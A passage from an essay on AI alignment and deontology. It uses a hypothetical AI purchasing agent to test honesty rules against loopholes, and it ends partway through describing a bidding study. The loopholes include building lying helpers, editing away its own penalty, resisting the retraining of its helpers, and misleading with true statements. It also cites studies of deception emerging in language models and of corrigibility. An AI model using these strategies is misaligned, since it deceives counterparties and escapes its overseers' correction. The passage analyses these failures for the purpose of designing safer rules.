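Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may break a rule once to avoid breaking it more often. With promises, this often seems permissible. Portmore discusses Joe, who has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but can help either Mark alone or both Bill and Frank. Most people think he should break his promise to Mark. But if breaking that promise would only enable David to keep David's own promises to Bill and Frank, most people think Joe should help Mark. Portmore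 concludes that people have a special responsibility for their own promises, and that this responsibility extends over time.

It seems that an agent may not kill one person to avoid having killed more. In a case from Frances Kamm, an agent has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He can save them only by shooting a sixth person and putting the body over the bomb. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people instead of one, yet it seems clear that he must not shoot. Kamm's lecture on the trolley problem in *Who Turned the Trolley?* discusses the related question of whether someone who would otherwise kill many people may kill fewer others instead, in cases where someone who would otherwise only let many die may not.

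Kamm uses the bomb case to argue that constraints come from the status of the victims, not from agents' concern with their own record. Portmore replies that the agent wronged the five when he planted the bomb, and nothing he does now can change that. Shooting the sixth person would wrong somebody else, so an agent who wants to wrong as few people as possible should not shoot.

Portmore's reply depends on when a wrong takes place, and the buyer's designer has to settle the same question. Suppose the buyer sent a forecast it knew to be false to five suppliers this morning, and they will read it at noon. It can still recall the message, but only by lying to the mail administrator. If a lie counts when the buyer sends it, the buyer has already told five, so the all-times formula gives −250 for doing nothing and −300 for lying again, and forbids the new lie. If a lie counts when it misleads someone,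 doing nothing still scores −250 but deceiving the administrator scores only −50, so the formula requires the new lie.

The definition also affects how the buyer makes amends. In another of Portmore's cases, you have poisoned one person and Yasmin has poisoned two. You have enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. Portmore thinks a defender of constraints can tell you to save the two, since the rule was against poisoning people and you have already broken it. Similarly, a buyer that counts lies when it tells them may correct the freight agent's two lies before its own, whereas a buyer that counts misled suppliers would correct its own lie first.

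Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, argues that agent-relativity alone does not explain why an agent may not kill one person to prevent itself from killing five. Johnson rejects the view that agents may break a constraint to reduce their own total violations, and defends constraints that are relative to both agent and time. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases constraints on the relation between an agent and the people it would wrong. Portmore himself holds that an agent may not commit one murder to prevent a few later murders of its own, but should if it would prevent dozens of its own, or hundreds by other people.

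A designer who agrees with Johnson about lying does not have to give the buyer aims that change from day to day. Dougherty and Setiya's proposal singled out wrongs committed to prevent other wrongs. If we apply it only to the buyer's own lies, we get:

U = m − 50 × (my lies) − 200 × (my lies told to prevent other lies)

Honesty with the technician now scores −100, and lying scores −50 − 200 = −250, so the buyer tells the truth. The formula covers the buyer's lies at all times, so its ranking is the same on Monday and Tuesday, and neither broker can exploit it. The buyer would still lie today to prevent six later lies, because −250 is better than −300, but the designer can raise this limit by increasing the 200-point penalty.

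Portmore objects that proposals of this kind go wrong in Joe's case, because they forbid him to break one promise in order to keep two. The objection is a good one for promises, but the designer can avoid it by writing separate rules, so that the extra term applies to lies but not to promises.

The answer may also depend on whom the buyer would wrong. Hammerton's *Patient-Relativity in Morality* adds a distinction between patient-relative and patient-neutral rules, where a "patient" is someone affected by an act. Breaking a promise to a supplier to keep two more important promises to the same supplier seems easier to justify than sacrificing one supplier's interests for another's.

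### Two forbidden acts that help everyone

A rule that judges each act separately can also go wrong when the effects of several acts combine. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) describes Mary, who works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are being unjustly tortured with electric currents. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials.

| Mary's act | Effect on A | Effect on B |
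|---|---|---|
| Turn the first dial | −1 | +2 |
| Turn the second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Turn both | +1 | +1 |

Most deontologists think it is wrong to harm one innocent person to give another a somewhat larger benefit. On this view, Mary may not turn the first dial, and she may not turn the second whether or not she has turned the first. Huemer adds the principle that if one act is wrong, and a second is wrong given that you do the first, then doing both is wrong. So Mary must leave both dials alone, even though turning both would help both prisoners.

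The buyer could face a similar choice about confidential information. Suppose it must not show one supplier's cost figures to another. Showing the Ohio supplier's figures to the Quebec supplier would cost Ohio $1,000 and gain Quebec $2,000, and showing Quebec's figures to Ohio would do the reverse. If the buyer made both disclosures, each supplier would gain $1,000. A buyer that subtracts 50 for each breach refuses both. If the designer adds an exception for acts that leave every supplier better off, the buyer may send both sets of figures in one email but not in two separate emails. Huemer thinks this can't be right, because whether some behaviour is permissible should not depend on whether we call it one act or two.

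An obvious response is that both prisoners would agree to Mary turning both dials, but Huemer answers that they might not. A prisoner who deserves no torture could reasonably consent only to her turning the dial that helps him, even if he would rather she turn both than neither.

If you have stolen $100 from one person, you may not steal $50 from another to help pay it back, so turning the second dial can't be justified as making up for the harm that the first one did to A. Huemer also supposes that Mary finds A in greater pain and has forgotten whether she or another guard caused it. It seems absurd that she should have to find out before deciding whether to turn the second dial. And if she had turned the dials ten years apart, deontologists would call both acts wrong, so Huemer sees no reason to judge differently when the gap is one second.

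Huemer concludes that consequentialism is the only natural way out, because it permits turning either dial alone as well as turning both. A designer has less drastic options. The buyer could judge a whole plan before starting it, and go ahead if the plan benefits everyone whose confidence it breaks. It would then have to complete the plan. If it sent Ohio's figures to Quebec and then stopped because it treated the second disclosure as a new breach, Ohio would be worse off. Making both disclosures in a single email to both suppliers removes this risk. Better still, the buyer could ask the suppliers first and drop the plan if either says no.

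### Splitting one risk into many

The reverse can also happen, where each act looks harmless but the series does not. Suppose a freight-pooling service would save each of 100 suppliers $1,000, but would leak one randomly chosen supplier's price list, costing that supplier $20,000. Each supplier's expected loss from the leak is $200, so its expected net gain is $800. A rule against exposing suppliers' secrets still forbids the buyer to sign them all up, because one supplier's prices are certain to be leaked.

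Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, argues against rules that forbid acting in everyone's expected interests. When you deal with one person, it is fine to act in that person's expected interests, and many such dealings can together amount to dealing with a group. So on Hare's view, the buyer should sign up all 100 suppliers.

Barrington tests absolute rules using Hare's principle of Weak Agglomeration. A theory violates this principle if it forbids an act but permits all of the smaller acts that make it up. Hare argues that if each part is innocent, so is the whole. A designer who is sure that the whole is wrong can instead conclude that the rule must forbid at least one of the parts.

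The buyer that rounds its expected breaches to the nearest 0.1 fails this test. It will not tell a flat lie, which counts as 1 expected breach. But it could replace the lie with 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of sending a false message. The 0.01 expected breaches in each step round to zero, so the rule allows all 100. The expected number of false messages is then 1, the same as for the flat lie.

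To prevent this, Barrington proposes finer rounding for agents that have already taken some risk, but does not say how much finer. The limit could start at 0.05 and halve after every risky statement. The total risk would then never exceed 0.1, so the buyer could no longer take all 100 steps. But after ten risky statements the buyer could not accept a risk above about 0.00005, which would leave very little it could say. If the limit went back to 0.05 with every new deal, the buyer could spread the 100 steps over 100 deals. It would be better to add together the risks that serve the same purpose, wherever they occur, and apply a fresh limit to unrelated risks.

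A buyer with a finite weight doesn't need this repair. It subtracts 0.5 for each of the 100 steps, or 50 in total, the same as it subtracts for one certain lie. It therefore gains nothing by splitting a lie into steps.

### What the rule has to specify

A designer can use these questions to check a draft of the buyer's rule, or of any other rule about an agent's own actions. Each question comes with a case for testing whether the draft answers it.

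1. Whose acts count? The freight agent will tell two lies unless the buyer tells one.
2. Do later breaches count as much as present ones? A faulty update will make the buyer lie twice on Thursday unless it lies today.
3. What counts as arranging a breach? The buyer agrees on Monday to a penalty that will make lying worthwhile on Tuesday.
4. When does a breach take place? The buyer has sent a false forecast that nobody has read.
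5. What must the agent do to prevent its own later breaches? A $10 patch would block the faulty update.
6. What should the agent do if every option is a breach? The buyer has promised the same delivery slot to three suppliers.
7. Which acts does the rule judge together? The buyer can send two suppliers' figures in one email or in two, or divide a lie into 100 small risks.
8. What can outweigh a breach? The buyer could save $60,000 with one lie, or prevent six later lies of its own.

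## Keeping the rule through delegation, successors and self-modification

A buyer that can write software, hire contractors or train its own replacement can profit from lies told by others. The own-lies formula penalizes only the buyer's own lies, so a buyer that follows it perfectly might still fill the manufacturer's purchasing department with agents that lie.

### A helper that lies

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 2*, argues that a superintelligent AI could have preferences about what it does along the way as well as about results. He calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action is over, especially long after. He expects a superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, because an agent that wants ambitious things to happen is better at making them happen.

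One reply in 2025 was that an agent has a reason to pass on some of these preferences to whatever it builds, but not others. An AI that wants more people to live has a reason to build a successor that wants the same, since that successor will save more people. An AI that objects only to committing murder itself has no such reason to build a successor that shares its objection, because the successor's murders would not be its own.

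The same is true of lies. Suppose a lie to a supplier would save $40,000, and the buyer can build a helper for free.

| Buyer's choice | Money | Buyer's lies | Helper's lies | Own-lies score | All-lies score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell the lie | 40 | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Build a helper that tells it | 40 | 0 | 1 | 40 | −10 |

Under the own-lies formula, the buyer builds the helper. Neither a penalty of 5,000 per lie nor lexical priority for the rule over money would prevent this, because the buyer itself tells no lies whether or not it builds the helper.

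If the buyer gave the helper an exact copy of its own formula, "my lies" would mean the helper's lies, and the helper would stay honest. But the buyer scores that option at 0, so it prefers a different helper. A helper with exactly the buyer's goals would maximise m − 50 × (the buyer's lies). It would lie to suppliers whenever that saved money, while taking care that the buyer never lied. Once the manufacturer retired the buyer, the second term would no longer affect the helper's choices.

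The rule does give the manufacturer some protection if it asks the buyer whether the helper will lie, because a false answer would be the buyer's own lie. With 40 at stake, the buyer scores a false answer at 40 − 50 = −10 and tells the truth. If the helper could tell ten such lies, a false answer would score 400 − 50 = 350, and the buyer would give it.

Some defenders of rules answer that if an AI that really valued integrity were told to build an honest successor, it would either do so or openly refuse. Their critics accept this, but doubt that anyone knows how to build an AI whose integrity extends to building successors and lasts as the AI becomes more capable.

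### Editing itself

The buyer has more reason to protect its rule from changes to its own code. Suppose it could delete the 50-point penalty and would then tell the lie worth 40. Its present formula scores that result at 40 − 50 = −10, so it keeps the penalty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate the general point with a paperclip-making AI that considers switching to thumbtacks. Before switching, it still judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, and keeping the old goal will probably lead to more.

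This protects the buyer's rule only if the edited buyer still counts as "me". One participant in the 2025 discussion found it bizarre that anyone would refuse to edit away a moral rule and yet leave it out of a successor, since a future self is a kind of successor. The own-lies formula makes this distinction, which is hard to draw for software. If the buyer copies its memories into a new model and shuts the old one down, it could be said to have edited itself or to have built a successor. A designer could define "I" by role, so that it covers any system that negotiates from the buyer's account. The formula must also count future lies, because a lies-now buyer, which counts only the lies it tells in the present, would delete the penalty today to lie tomorrow.

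An agent that cares only about outcomes sometimes has a reason to give itself a rule. Omohundro noted that an AI might change its utility function to improve how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues develop the idea. Suppose a supplier would grant a discount of 8 if it could be sure that the buyer would not later misreport its sales, and misreporting would gain the buyer 5. A buyer that wants only money cannot make a believable promise, because it would misreport when the time came. If the supplier can inspect the buyer's code, the buyer gains 8 by adding a real penalty of 50 per lie to its utility function. It then no longer wants to misreport or to remove the penalty.

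An agent has reason to change the formula that defines its goals only if the change scores better by the old formula, the agent cares how others will treat it, and they can see at least part of the new formula. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone around it to leave its goals as they are. A purchasing agent is not that powerful, and if suppliers could inspect its successors, it would have a reason to make the successors honest too.

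### Counting the lies of agents the buyer controls

An obvious repair is to widen the penalty:

U = m − 50 × (my lies + lies by any agent I build, instruct or control)

The lying helper now scores −10, so the buyer doesn't build it. If false statements made in good faith count too, the buyer also becomes more careful about honest helpers that make mistakes. Suppose a helper would save 30 by making 100 statements, each with a 1% chance of being false. On average, one would be false, so the helper scores 30 − 50 = −20. The buyer will pay to have the statements checked or do without the helper.

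The phrase "build, instruct or control" needs a careful definition. If only control counted, the buyer could build a liar and then give up control of it. If everything the buyer has ever built counts, the buyer has a reason to try to keep control of its helpers even after the manufacturer has taken them over. For example, it would gain by resisting if the manufacturer decided to retrain one as a more aggressive negotiator.

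That resistance would conflict with corrigibility, another property designers want. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They looked for utility functions that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. The agent also had to pass this behaviour on to any new subsystem and keep it through self-modification. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

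The wider penalty can also lead the buyer itself to lie. Suppose a fault will make two of its helpers tell one lie each, and the buyer can prevent this only by lying to a technician. Staying honest scores −100 and lying scores −50, so the buyer lies. It now treats its helpers' lies the way the all-lies formula treats everyone's lies.

### Responsibility for what one builds

Byrnes answers the successor argument by appealing to responsibility. Someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even without pulling the trigger. Byrnes suggests that this idea could extend a preference about one's own conduct to successors, though he is unsure whether it leaves loopholes or would survive close philosophical scrutiny.

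For the buyer, responsibility could mean a charge at the moment it sets another agent to work:

U = m − 50 × (my lies) − 50 × (lies I expect from an agent when I build, hire or instruct it)

The penalty for building a liar has to grow with the number of lies it is expected to tell. With a flat penalty of 50, the buyer could build a liar that told ten lies worth 40 each and score 400 − 50 = 350. With a penalty of 50 for each expected lie, the score would be 400 − 500 = −100.

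Under this formula, the buyer tells the technician the truth about the faulty helpers. The formula would subtract 50 if the buyer lied, but it subtracts nothing for the helpers' lies, because the buyer expected none when it built them. For the same reason, the buyer has nothing to gain by stopping the manufacturer from retraining a helper.

The responsibility charge also gives the buyer a reason to pass the rule on to a helper it builds. A helper that followed the plain own-lies formula would build a liar. If the buyer foresees this, it has to count that liar's lies when it builds the helper, so it does better to include the charge in the helper's formula. A charge that covered only the lies the buyer intended would miss this case, because the buyer could build the helper just to save money, and the helper could then build the liar without the buyer intending any lies.

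This repair depends on the buyer's forecasts. A buyer that underestimates how often its helpers will lie pays too small a charge, so the manufacturer should compare the forecasts with what the helpers later do. The buyer could also look for ways to spread falsehoods without building, hiring or instructing anyone, such as leaving a misleading draft budget where a careless trade journalist will find it. Joe Carlsmith discusses this kind of worry in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where an AI with long-term goals might look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest plan that its other concerns do not rule out.

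### Keeping a property of the world at every moment

Byrnes also considers an AI that wants the world to keep some property continuously. An AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock the person somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later, but it cannot do this if it wants the person to have power the whole time. This continuous preference is not about the AI itself, so a successor can share it without changing its meaning.

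The buyer's version might be that nobody ever lies on the manufacturer's behalf:

U = m − 50 × (lies told for the manufacturer)

The buyer will not build a helper that lies, and it has a reason to give every successor the same formula. But the freight agent works for the manufacturer too, so the buyer will again lie once to stop that agent from lying twice.

Taking "never" literally makes things worse. Suppose the buyer loses 50 once if anyone ever lies for the manufacturer, and nothing for further lies. After the freight agent's first lie, the buyer loses nothing more by lying itself, however often it does so.

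### When the repaired rule becomes a goal about the world

The table shows what a buyer does under each version of the rule. In the last three columns, the buyer can prevent two lies by telling one, and no money is at stake.

| What the formula counts | Builds a helper to lie for 40 | Lies to stop its own helpers | Lies to stop the freight agent | Lies to stop another company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
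| My lies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lies by me and agents I build, instruct or control | No | Yes | No | No |
| My lies, and those I expect when I set an agent to work | No | No | No | No |
| Lies told for the manufacturer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| All lies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the buyer will break a rule to reduce how often others break it, the rule has become a goal about the world or some part of it. Counting lies told by the buyer's helpers makes the rule a goal about the helpers, and counting lies told for the manufacturer makes it a goal about the company. The responsibility charge closes the gap that the lying helper exploited without turning the rule into a goal of this kind.

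Critics of Byrnes say that the versions with the fewest loopholes look more like goals about consequences than rules about kinds of act. They are partly right, since the responsibility charge depends on what other agents will do. But a rule about an agent's own acts can refer to results, as a rule against killing does. The buyer forecasts its helpers' lies only to judge its own decision to build them. So the successor argument shows that designers must account for delegation when they write the rule, but not that an agent must replace the rule with a goal about the world.

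### Switching between two rankings

According to another argument, an agent that uses one utility function in some situations and a different one in others has a reason, while it is using the first, to rewrite itself so that it always uses the first.

Suppose the buyer uses the own-lies formula with cardboard suppliers but counts only money when it deals with hauliers. On Monday it is negotiating haulage, and on Tuesday it will have the chance to tell a cardboard supplier a lie worth 40. Since it counts only money on Monday, it ranks being honest on Tuesday as a loss of 40. If it can pay 5 to rewrite itself to count only money everywhere, it will do so, because it expects a net gain of 35.

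But the reverse happens if cardboard comes first. On Monday the buyer uses the own-lies formula and expects to tell a haulier a lie worth 40 on Tuesday. That lie scores −10 on Monday's ranking. Rewriting itself to follow the own-lies formula everywhere costs 5 and so scores −5, so the buyer does that instead. The argument gives an agent that switches rankings a reason to settle on one, but does not favour money over honesty. The buyer may just keep whichever ranking it is using when it first gets the chance to edit itself.

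The argument also assumes that each ranking covers what happens while the other is in use. If the buyer cares only about haulage costs when it negotiates haulage, Tuesday's cardboard deal doesn't affect Monday's score, so paying 5 for the rewrite is a waste.

A designer who wants different rules for different suppliers can avoid the problem with a single formula:

U = m − 50 × (my lies to cardboard suppliers)

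On Monday this buyer would score the rewrite at 40 − 5 − 50 = −15 and so refuse it. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it learns the answer, it doesn't need to change its utility function, except perhaps to save the memory used by the part that no longer applies.

In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and MacDermott disagree about a hypothetical AI that can carry out a six-month machine-learning project but would not hack into a server to get more chips. Gillen accepts that an AI with a rule against such strategies could exist and be stable, because the rule would be as much a part of its goal as the research. But Gillen thinks giving an AI the rule would be about as hard as giving it the right goal about outcomes.

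MacDermott has in mind an AI that has no such rule but has learned to combine the tactics people use, which don't include hacking. An AI can plan ahead in chess and still choose its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, so MacDermott sees no reason why it must search everything it knows for ways to finish the project. Gillen replies that new research constantly requires an agent to notice what it lacks and find it, and that an agent trained to do this would probably do the same when it needs chips.

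They apply this to an AI trained to imitate one scientist's style of research. Gillen expects that after six months it might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and practise having them. If the style were part of its goal, it would plausibly keep the style even after finding that it made its research worse. Similarly, a buyer that is honest only because it has never thought of inventing a rival bid may one day study how other buyers get lower prices.

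### A successor with tidier preferences

An agent with incoherent preferences may have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences can't share all three of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which makes things worse from its maker's point of view because the maker prefers C.

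The buyer with the faulty forecast rule also had cyclic preferences, and preferred a forecast of 1,000 tonnes to one of 1,080. Suppose it builds a successor that prefers larger forecasts. The successor would pay $100 to change a forecast of 1,000 tonnes to 1,080, but the buyer would rather have kept the $100 and the forecast of 1,000.

Bales counts this among the drawbacks of avoiding exploitation, and also doubts that AI systems will rewrite themselves to avoid it. But a footnote limits the argument to a maker that cares about the outcomes in an agent-neutral way. A buyer that cares only about the forecasts it personally sends has no objection to what its successor sends, apart from the $100. So this drawback gives a buyer whose rule covers only its own acts little reason to make its successor share that rule.

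### Whether outcomes win when an agent reflects

Byrnes calls the remaining worry the "Internal Competition Argument". According to this argument, an AI starts with some preferences about outcomes and some about other things, and as it reflects on them, the preferences about outcomes displace the others. Byrnes thinks the argument is probably wrong, or at least overstated, and has not seen a compelling version of it.

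The buyer that considered deleting its penalty for lying kept it, because it judged the change by a formula that included the penalty. Anyone who predicts that reflection will lead the buyer to delete the penalty assumes it judges the change by money alone. Byrnes similarly criticizes people who speak of "optimization pressure" as if it came from outside the AI. An AI pursues what it wants by methods it is willing to use, and it may want to be honest.

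A better version of the argument starts from the point that reflection is partly about the future, including what sort of agent to become and what to build. A wish to save money bears on all of these questions, but a rule only against lying in the present bears on none of them, so a lies-now buyer that reflects on its future will judge by money alone. The all-times formula counts against the buyer's edits to itself but not against the lying helper. With the responsibility charge added, it counts against both. On this version, the agent judges by outcomes alone only when its rule doesn't bear on the question.

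Large stakes do not change this. The own-lies formula already allows a lie that saves 60, so the buyer can tell it without deleting the penalty. If the buyer deleted the penalty, it would also tell lies that save only 5, each of which its present formula scores at −45. By that formula, it does better to keep the penalty and tell only the lie that saves 60.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent endorses its rule. One of Byrnes's critics compares a rule about one's own acts to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may be happy to let another person pick them up, and might choose to lose the feeling if it got in the way. Defenders of rules answer that such disgust is only an impulse, while people who value integrity want to go on valuing it. A buyer could regard its own honesty in either way. If it sees the penalty as an obstacle to saving money, it is judging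 the penalty by that goal and will probably remove it.

Byrnes warns against assuming that an AI follows every rule grudgingly while looking for loopholes. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all their intelligence into being one. The critic replies that even a sincere agent looks for plans that satisfy all of its aims at once, and some of these plans will look like loopholes to everyone else. A buyer that sincerely objects only to its own lies would consider using the lying helper a good plan.

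*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as designing safeguards that an AI would not disable if it could. The paper notes that such problems were not obviously present in the language models of the time, which is partly why researchers disagree about whether they need solving. It suggests that the problems could appear later, in models that step back from a task to reconsider their priorities and whose preferences are unstable. A buyer that never reconsiders its priorities could keep a badly written rule for years, and lose it only after becoming capable enough to ask what the rule is for.

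## Judging how strong the pressure on a trained agent would be

An exploitable preference will change only if someone or something responds to the loss it causes, or to the prospect of a loss. Grace describes three ways this could happen. An agent may reform its own preferences, as the buyer could by editing itself. The people and selection processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones. And coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. Wasted money is a reason to change even if no one involved has heard of a coherence theorem.

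Grace also guesses that such reforms would settle a creature's existing preferences and would be much less likely to give it unrelated new ones. For example, a creature with no settled view about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls would probably come to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. It would be much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. If this is right, a buyer with the faulty forecast rule would develop a more coherent forecast rule, but would have no reason to start caring about other agents' forecasts. A buyer that follows the own-lies formula is already coherent, so this pressure would not affect its rule.

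The rule can still come under pressure because it costs money. In a footnote, Grace imagines that you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, but you have a reason to change it. A manufacturer that cares only about savings likewise has a reason to retrain an AI buyer that will not lie.

This second kind of pressure can be much larger than the first. Suppose the buyer sends 200 forecasts a year under the faulty rule, and one time in a thousand it meets a broker who can take $300 from it. Its expected loss is $60 a year. If it also negotiates 200 contracts a year, and a lie would save $8,000 in each of ten of them, refusing to lie costs the manufacturer $80,000 a year.

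### What training removes

Bales sets out the case for expecting training to make AI systems less exploitable. Developers work hard to make their systems capable, keep only the best ones, and increasingly use AI to help. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these efforts should also make systems less exploitable.

Bales accepts that training pushes in this direction but doubts that it removes every exploitable flaw. A flaw that no training task exposes does not lower the agent's reward. Removing a flaw also takes effort that could be used on other improvements. A developer with a month to work on the buyer could remove the cycle from its forecasts or teach it more about the cardboard market, and teaching it about the market would probably save more money. Computation is also limited, so an agent that distinguishes very many possible states of the world cannot work out expected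 utilities for all of them, and one that groups states together loses detail.

More capable agents may even find coherence harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because people notice more differences between their options and form preferences about them. Bales predicts only that AI systems will come closer to coherence than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

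### Rewards that punish the forbidden act

Whether training would also remove a rule against lying depends on what the training rewards. Barrington points out that coherence arguments assume a reward based only on the value of outcomes, and describes two ways to train a system with an absolute rule.

The first is to punish the forbidden act even when it works. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, would reward the system for prescribing the drug if the patient recovered and punish it severely if the patient died. Barrington's version would punish the system in either case, because the risk was too high. If the buyer's reward followed the own-lies formula, inventing a rival bid to save $8,000 would lower its reward, so training would give it no incentive to drop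 the rule.

The second design has two parts, a maximiser and a vetoer. The maximiser looks for the plan with the highest reward, but it can act only on plans that the vetoer allows. The designers train the vetoer separately to recognise unacceptable risks. Since a blocked plan achieves nothing, the maximiser learns to stop proposing plans that the vetoer will block.

Both designs depend on recognising the forbidden act. If the trainer catches each lie with probability q, the average penalty per lie is 50q. A lie that saves $8,000 then raises the agent's average reward if q is below 16%, and a lie that saves $40,000 does so if q is below 80%. In the two-part design, the maximiser has a similar reason to find dishonest plans that the vetoer fails to recognise.

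Barrington expects systems to look for loopholes. For example, an AI forbidden to kill people might instead make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves. Barrington therefore says that designers must specify duties precisely and train systems properly to follow them. This reply shows that a well-designed reward need not erode the rule, but designers must still decide what counts as a breach and detect it.

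### Keeping the letter of the rule

Suppose a developer trains a personal assistant to pursue some goal and to always ask its user before doing anything creative. One AI safety writer predicted that a very persuasive assistant would obey this rule but make it useless. If it could ask permission in a thousand ways, it would choose the one most likely to advance its goal.

The buyer has similar opportunities. It could truthfully tell the supplier that several other firms have been in touch this week, without adding that they all quoted more than $100,000. If the supplier then came down to $92,000, the own-lies formula would score this as 8, because the buyer told no lie. Training that rewards savings and punishes only false statements will therefore favour true statements that mislead.

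There is some evidence that training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares language models before and after training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. This training increased paltering, or misleading people with true statements, by 57.8% in a marketplace test and by about 8% and 4% in two other tests. Evaluators were more satisfied with the models after the training.

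Telling a model to be honest may not help much if its reward depends only on results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches. Simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the training reinforced the winners. Both models were instructed to stay truthful, but the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for Llama. That is about one more misleading pitch in every 200 for Qwen and one in every 300 for Llama. Llama's pitches also sold better after training, but Qwen's sold hardly any better with the method that increased misrepresentation most.

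*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents that know a customer is owed something, such as a refund, but whose employer would rather not provide it. Additional training towards honesty significantly reduced lying, but training towards the company's interests did not significantly increase it. These were small experiments on a few models, so they cannot rule out that much longer training towards the company's interests would gradually increase lying.

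Almost three years after predicting that agents would get round their rules, the AI safety writer partly withdrew the prediction. The problem still seemed real, but the writer had assumed that every rule was a fixed test that an agent would use its intelligence to work around. An agent can instead use its intelligence to apply the rule, by asking whether each new plan violates the rule's spirit. People can be committed to honesty in this way without trying to create as many instances of their own honesty as possible.

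The writer still had three worries. Continual training on profits or sales could distort an agent's rules. Some rules, such as one to defer to people, may have no clear meaning for a very capable agent that could persuade those people of anything. And an agent's idea of honesty might have odd gaps, so that it accepted plans anyone else would call dishonest. If such plans worked better than honest ones, the agent could come to use them often.

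A designer can get the buyer to follow the spirit of its rule more closely by penalising any attempt to mislead a supplier, even one made with true statements. The trainer then has to judge what the buyer was trying to make the supplier believe, which is harder than checking whether a rival bid exists.

### Planning well without a fixed goal

An agent that gets around its rule in one negotiation need not have a goal that lasts beyond that negotiation. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay on two common predictions of AI disaster, argues that an agent can plan capably without wanting the same outcome in every situation.

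The essay separates two features of goal-directed behaviour. An agent is internally coherent in some setting if its parts work towards the same end there, and it is behaviourally flexible if it can overcome obstacles to that end. If a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever for food, and it walks six when it starts further away, it shows some of both. But an agent can have both features while pursuing different ends in different settings. An AI assistant might plan carefully both to get one user to a meeting and to answer another user's scientific question. Its goals would come from the requests, and only its standards for acceptable conduct would stay the same.

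Some arguments about advanced AI try to show that such a system will always pursue some outcome. The essay replies that this need not be the same outcome each time. Similarly, the buyer may want to sign a supplier in every negotiation without always wanting the same one. Training on many different tasks may even discourage a fixed goal, because an agent that pursued the same outcome regardless of its instructions would do badly at most of those tasks.

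A goal can also depend on how the agent achieves it. The essay describes a sprinter who wants a gold medal but would not poison the other runners, even if nobody would find out. The sprinter can plan and train intensely to win without treating fair competition as a means to the medal.

These arguments weaken the prediction that training for results will turn every rule into a goal about the world. They are weaker for a specialised buyer, whose instructions in every negotiation may amount to saving as much money as possible. Its training has much less of the variety that would discourage a fixed goal. The buyer could also learn to mislead suppliers within each negotiation without having any lasting goal. The essay itself acknowledges that consistent errors by human raters might produce an agent that tells people what they want to hear.

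One reader of the essay objected that a single unlucky instruction might cause a disaster. An agent that took on a dangerous goal for one task could give the same instruction to copies of itself, or build another AI that kept the goal permanently. This is a reason to check what lasting effects an agent's actions during a task could have, even if the agent forgets the task's goal afterwards.

### Competition between agents

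Grace thinks coherent agents have an advantage because they waste less effort. Two people who take turns driving towards different places will not get far in either direction. A company that has three chief executives in a row with different priorities may spend much of its time introducing policies and then cancelling them. A rival with steady aims could achieve more with the same resources.

Yet organisations that face strong competition often keep decision procedures that could make them exploitable. In Bales's example, a company board has three members who vote on options X, Y and Z. Their rankings could be as follows:

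| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board that votes by majority can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. This happens when one majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. Democracies can develop a similar cycle over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Many remain democracies even though they compete with other countries for economic, political and military power. Bales infers that exploitation is rarely a serious problem for these institutions, or that voting has benefits that make up for it.

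Bales does not treat this as decisive, and the comparison with AI is imperfect. People value a vote partly because it gives them a say, and a purchasing agent's forecast rule has no such benefit. Retraining the agent may also be much easier than reforming a government. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But she adds that well-designed computers can do some things that took humans that long.

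Competition may put more pressure on honesty than on incoherence, because a lie can win a contract. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bid for work in 50 scenarios. They used six models that ranked near the top in late 2025. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, costs and limitations. A client, also a language model, chose based on what the bidders told it. The agents then reviewed what had happened and rewrote their strategies.

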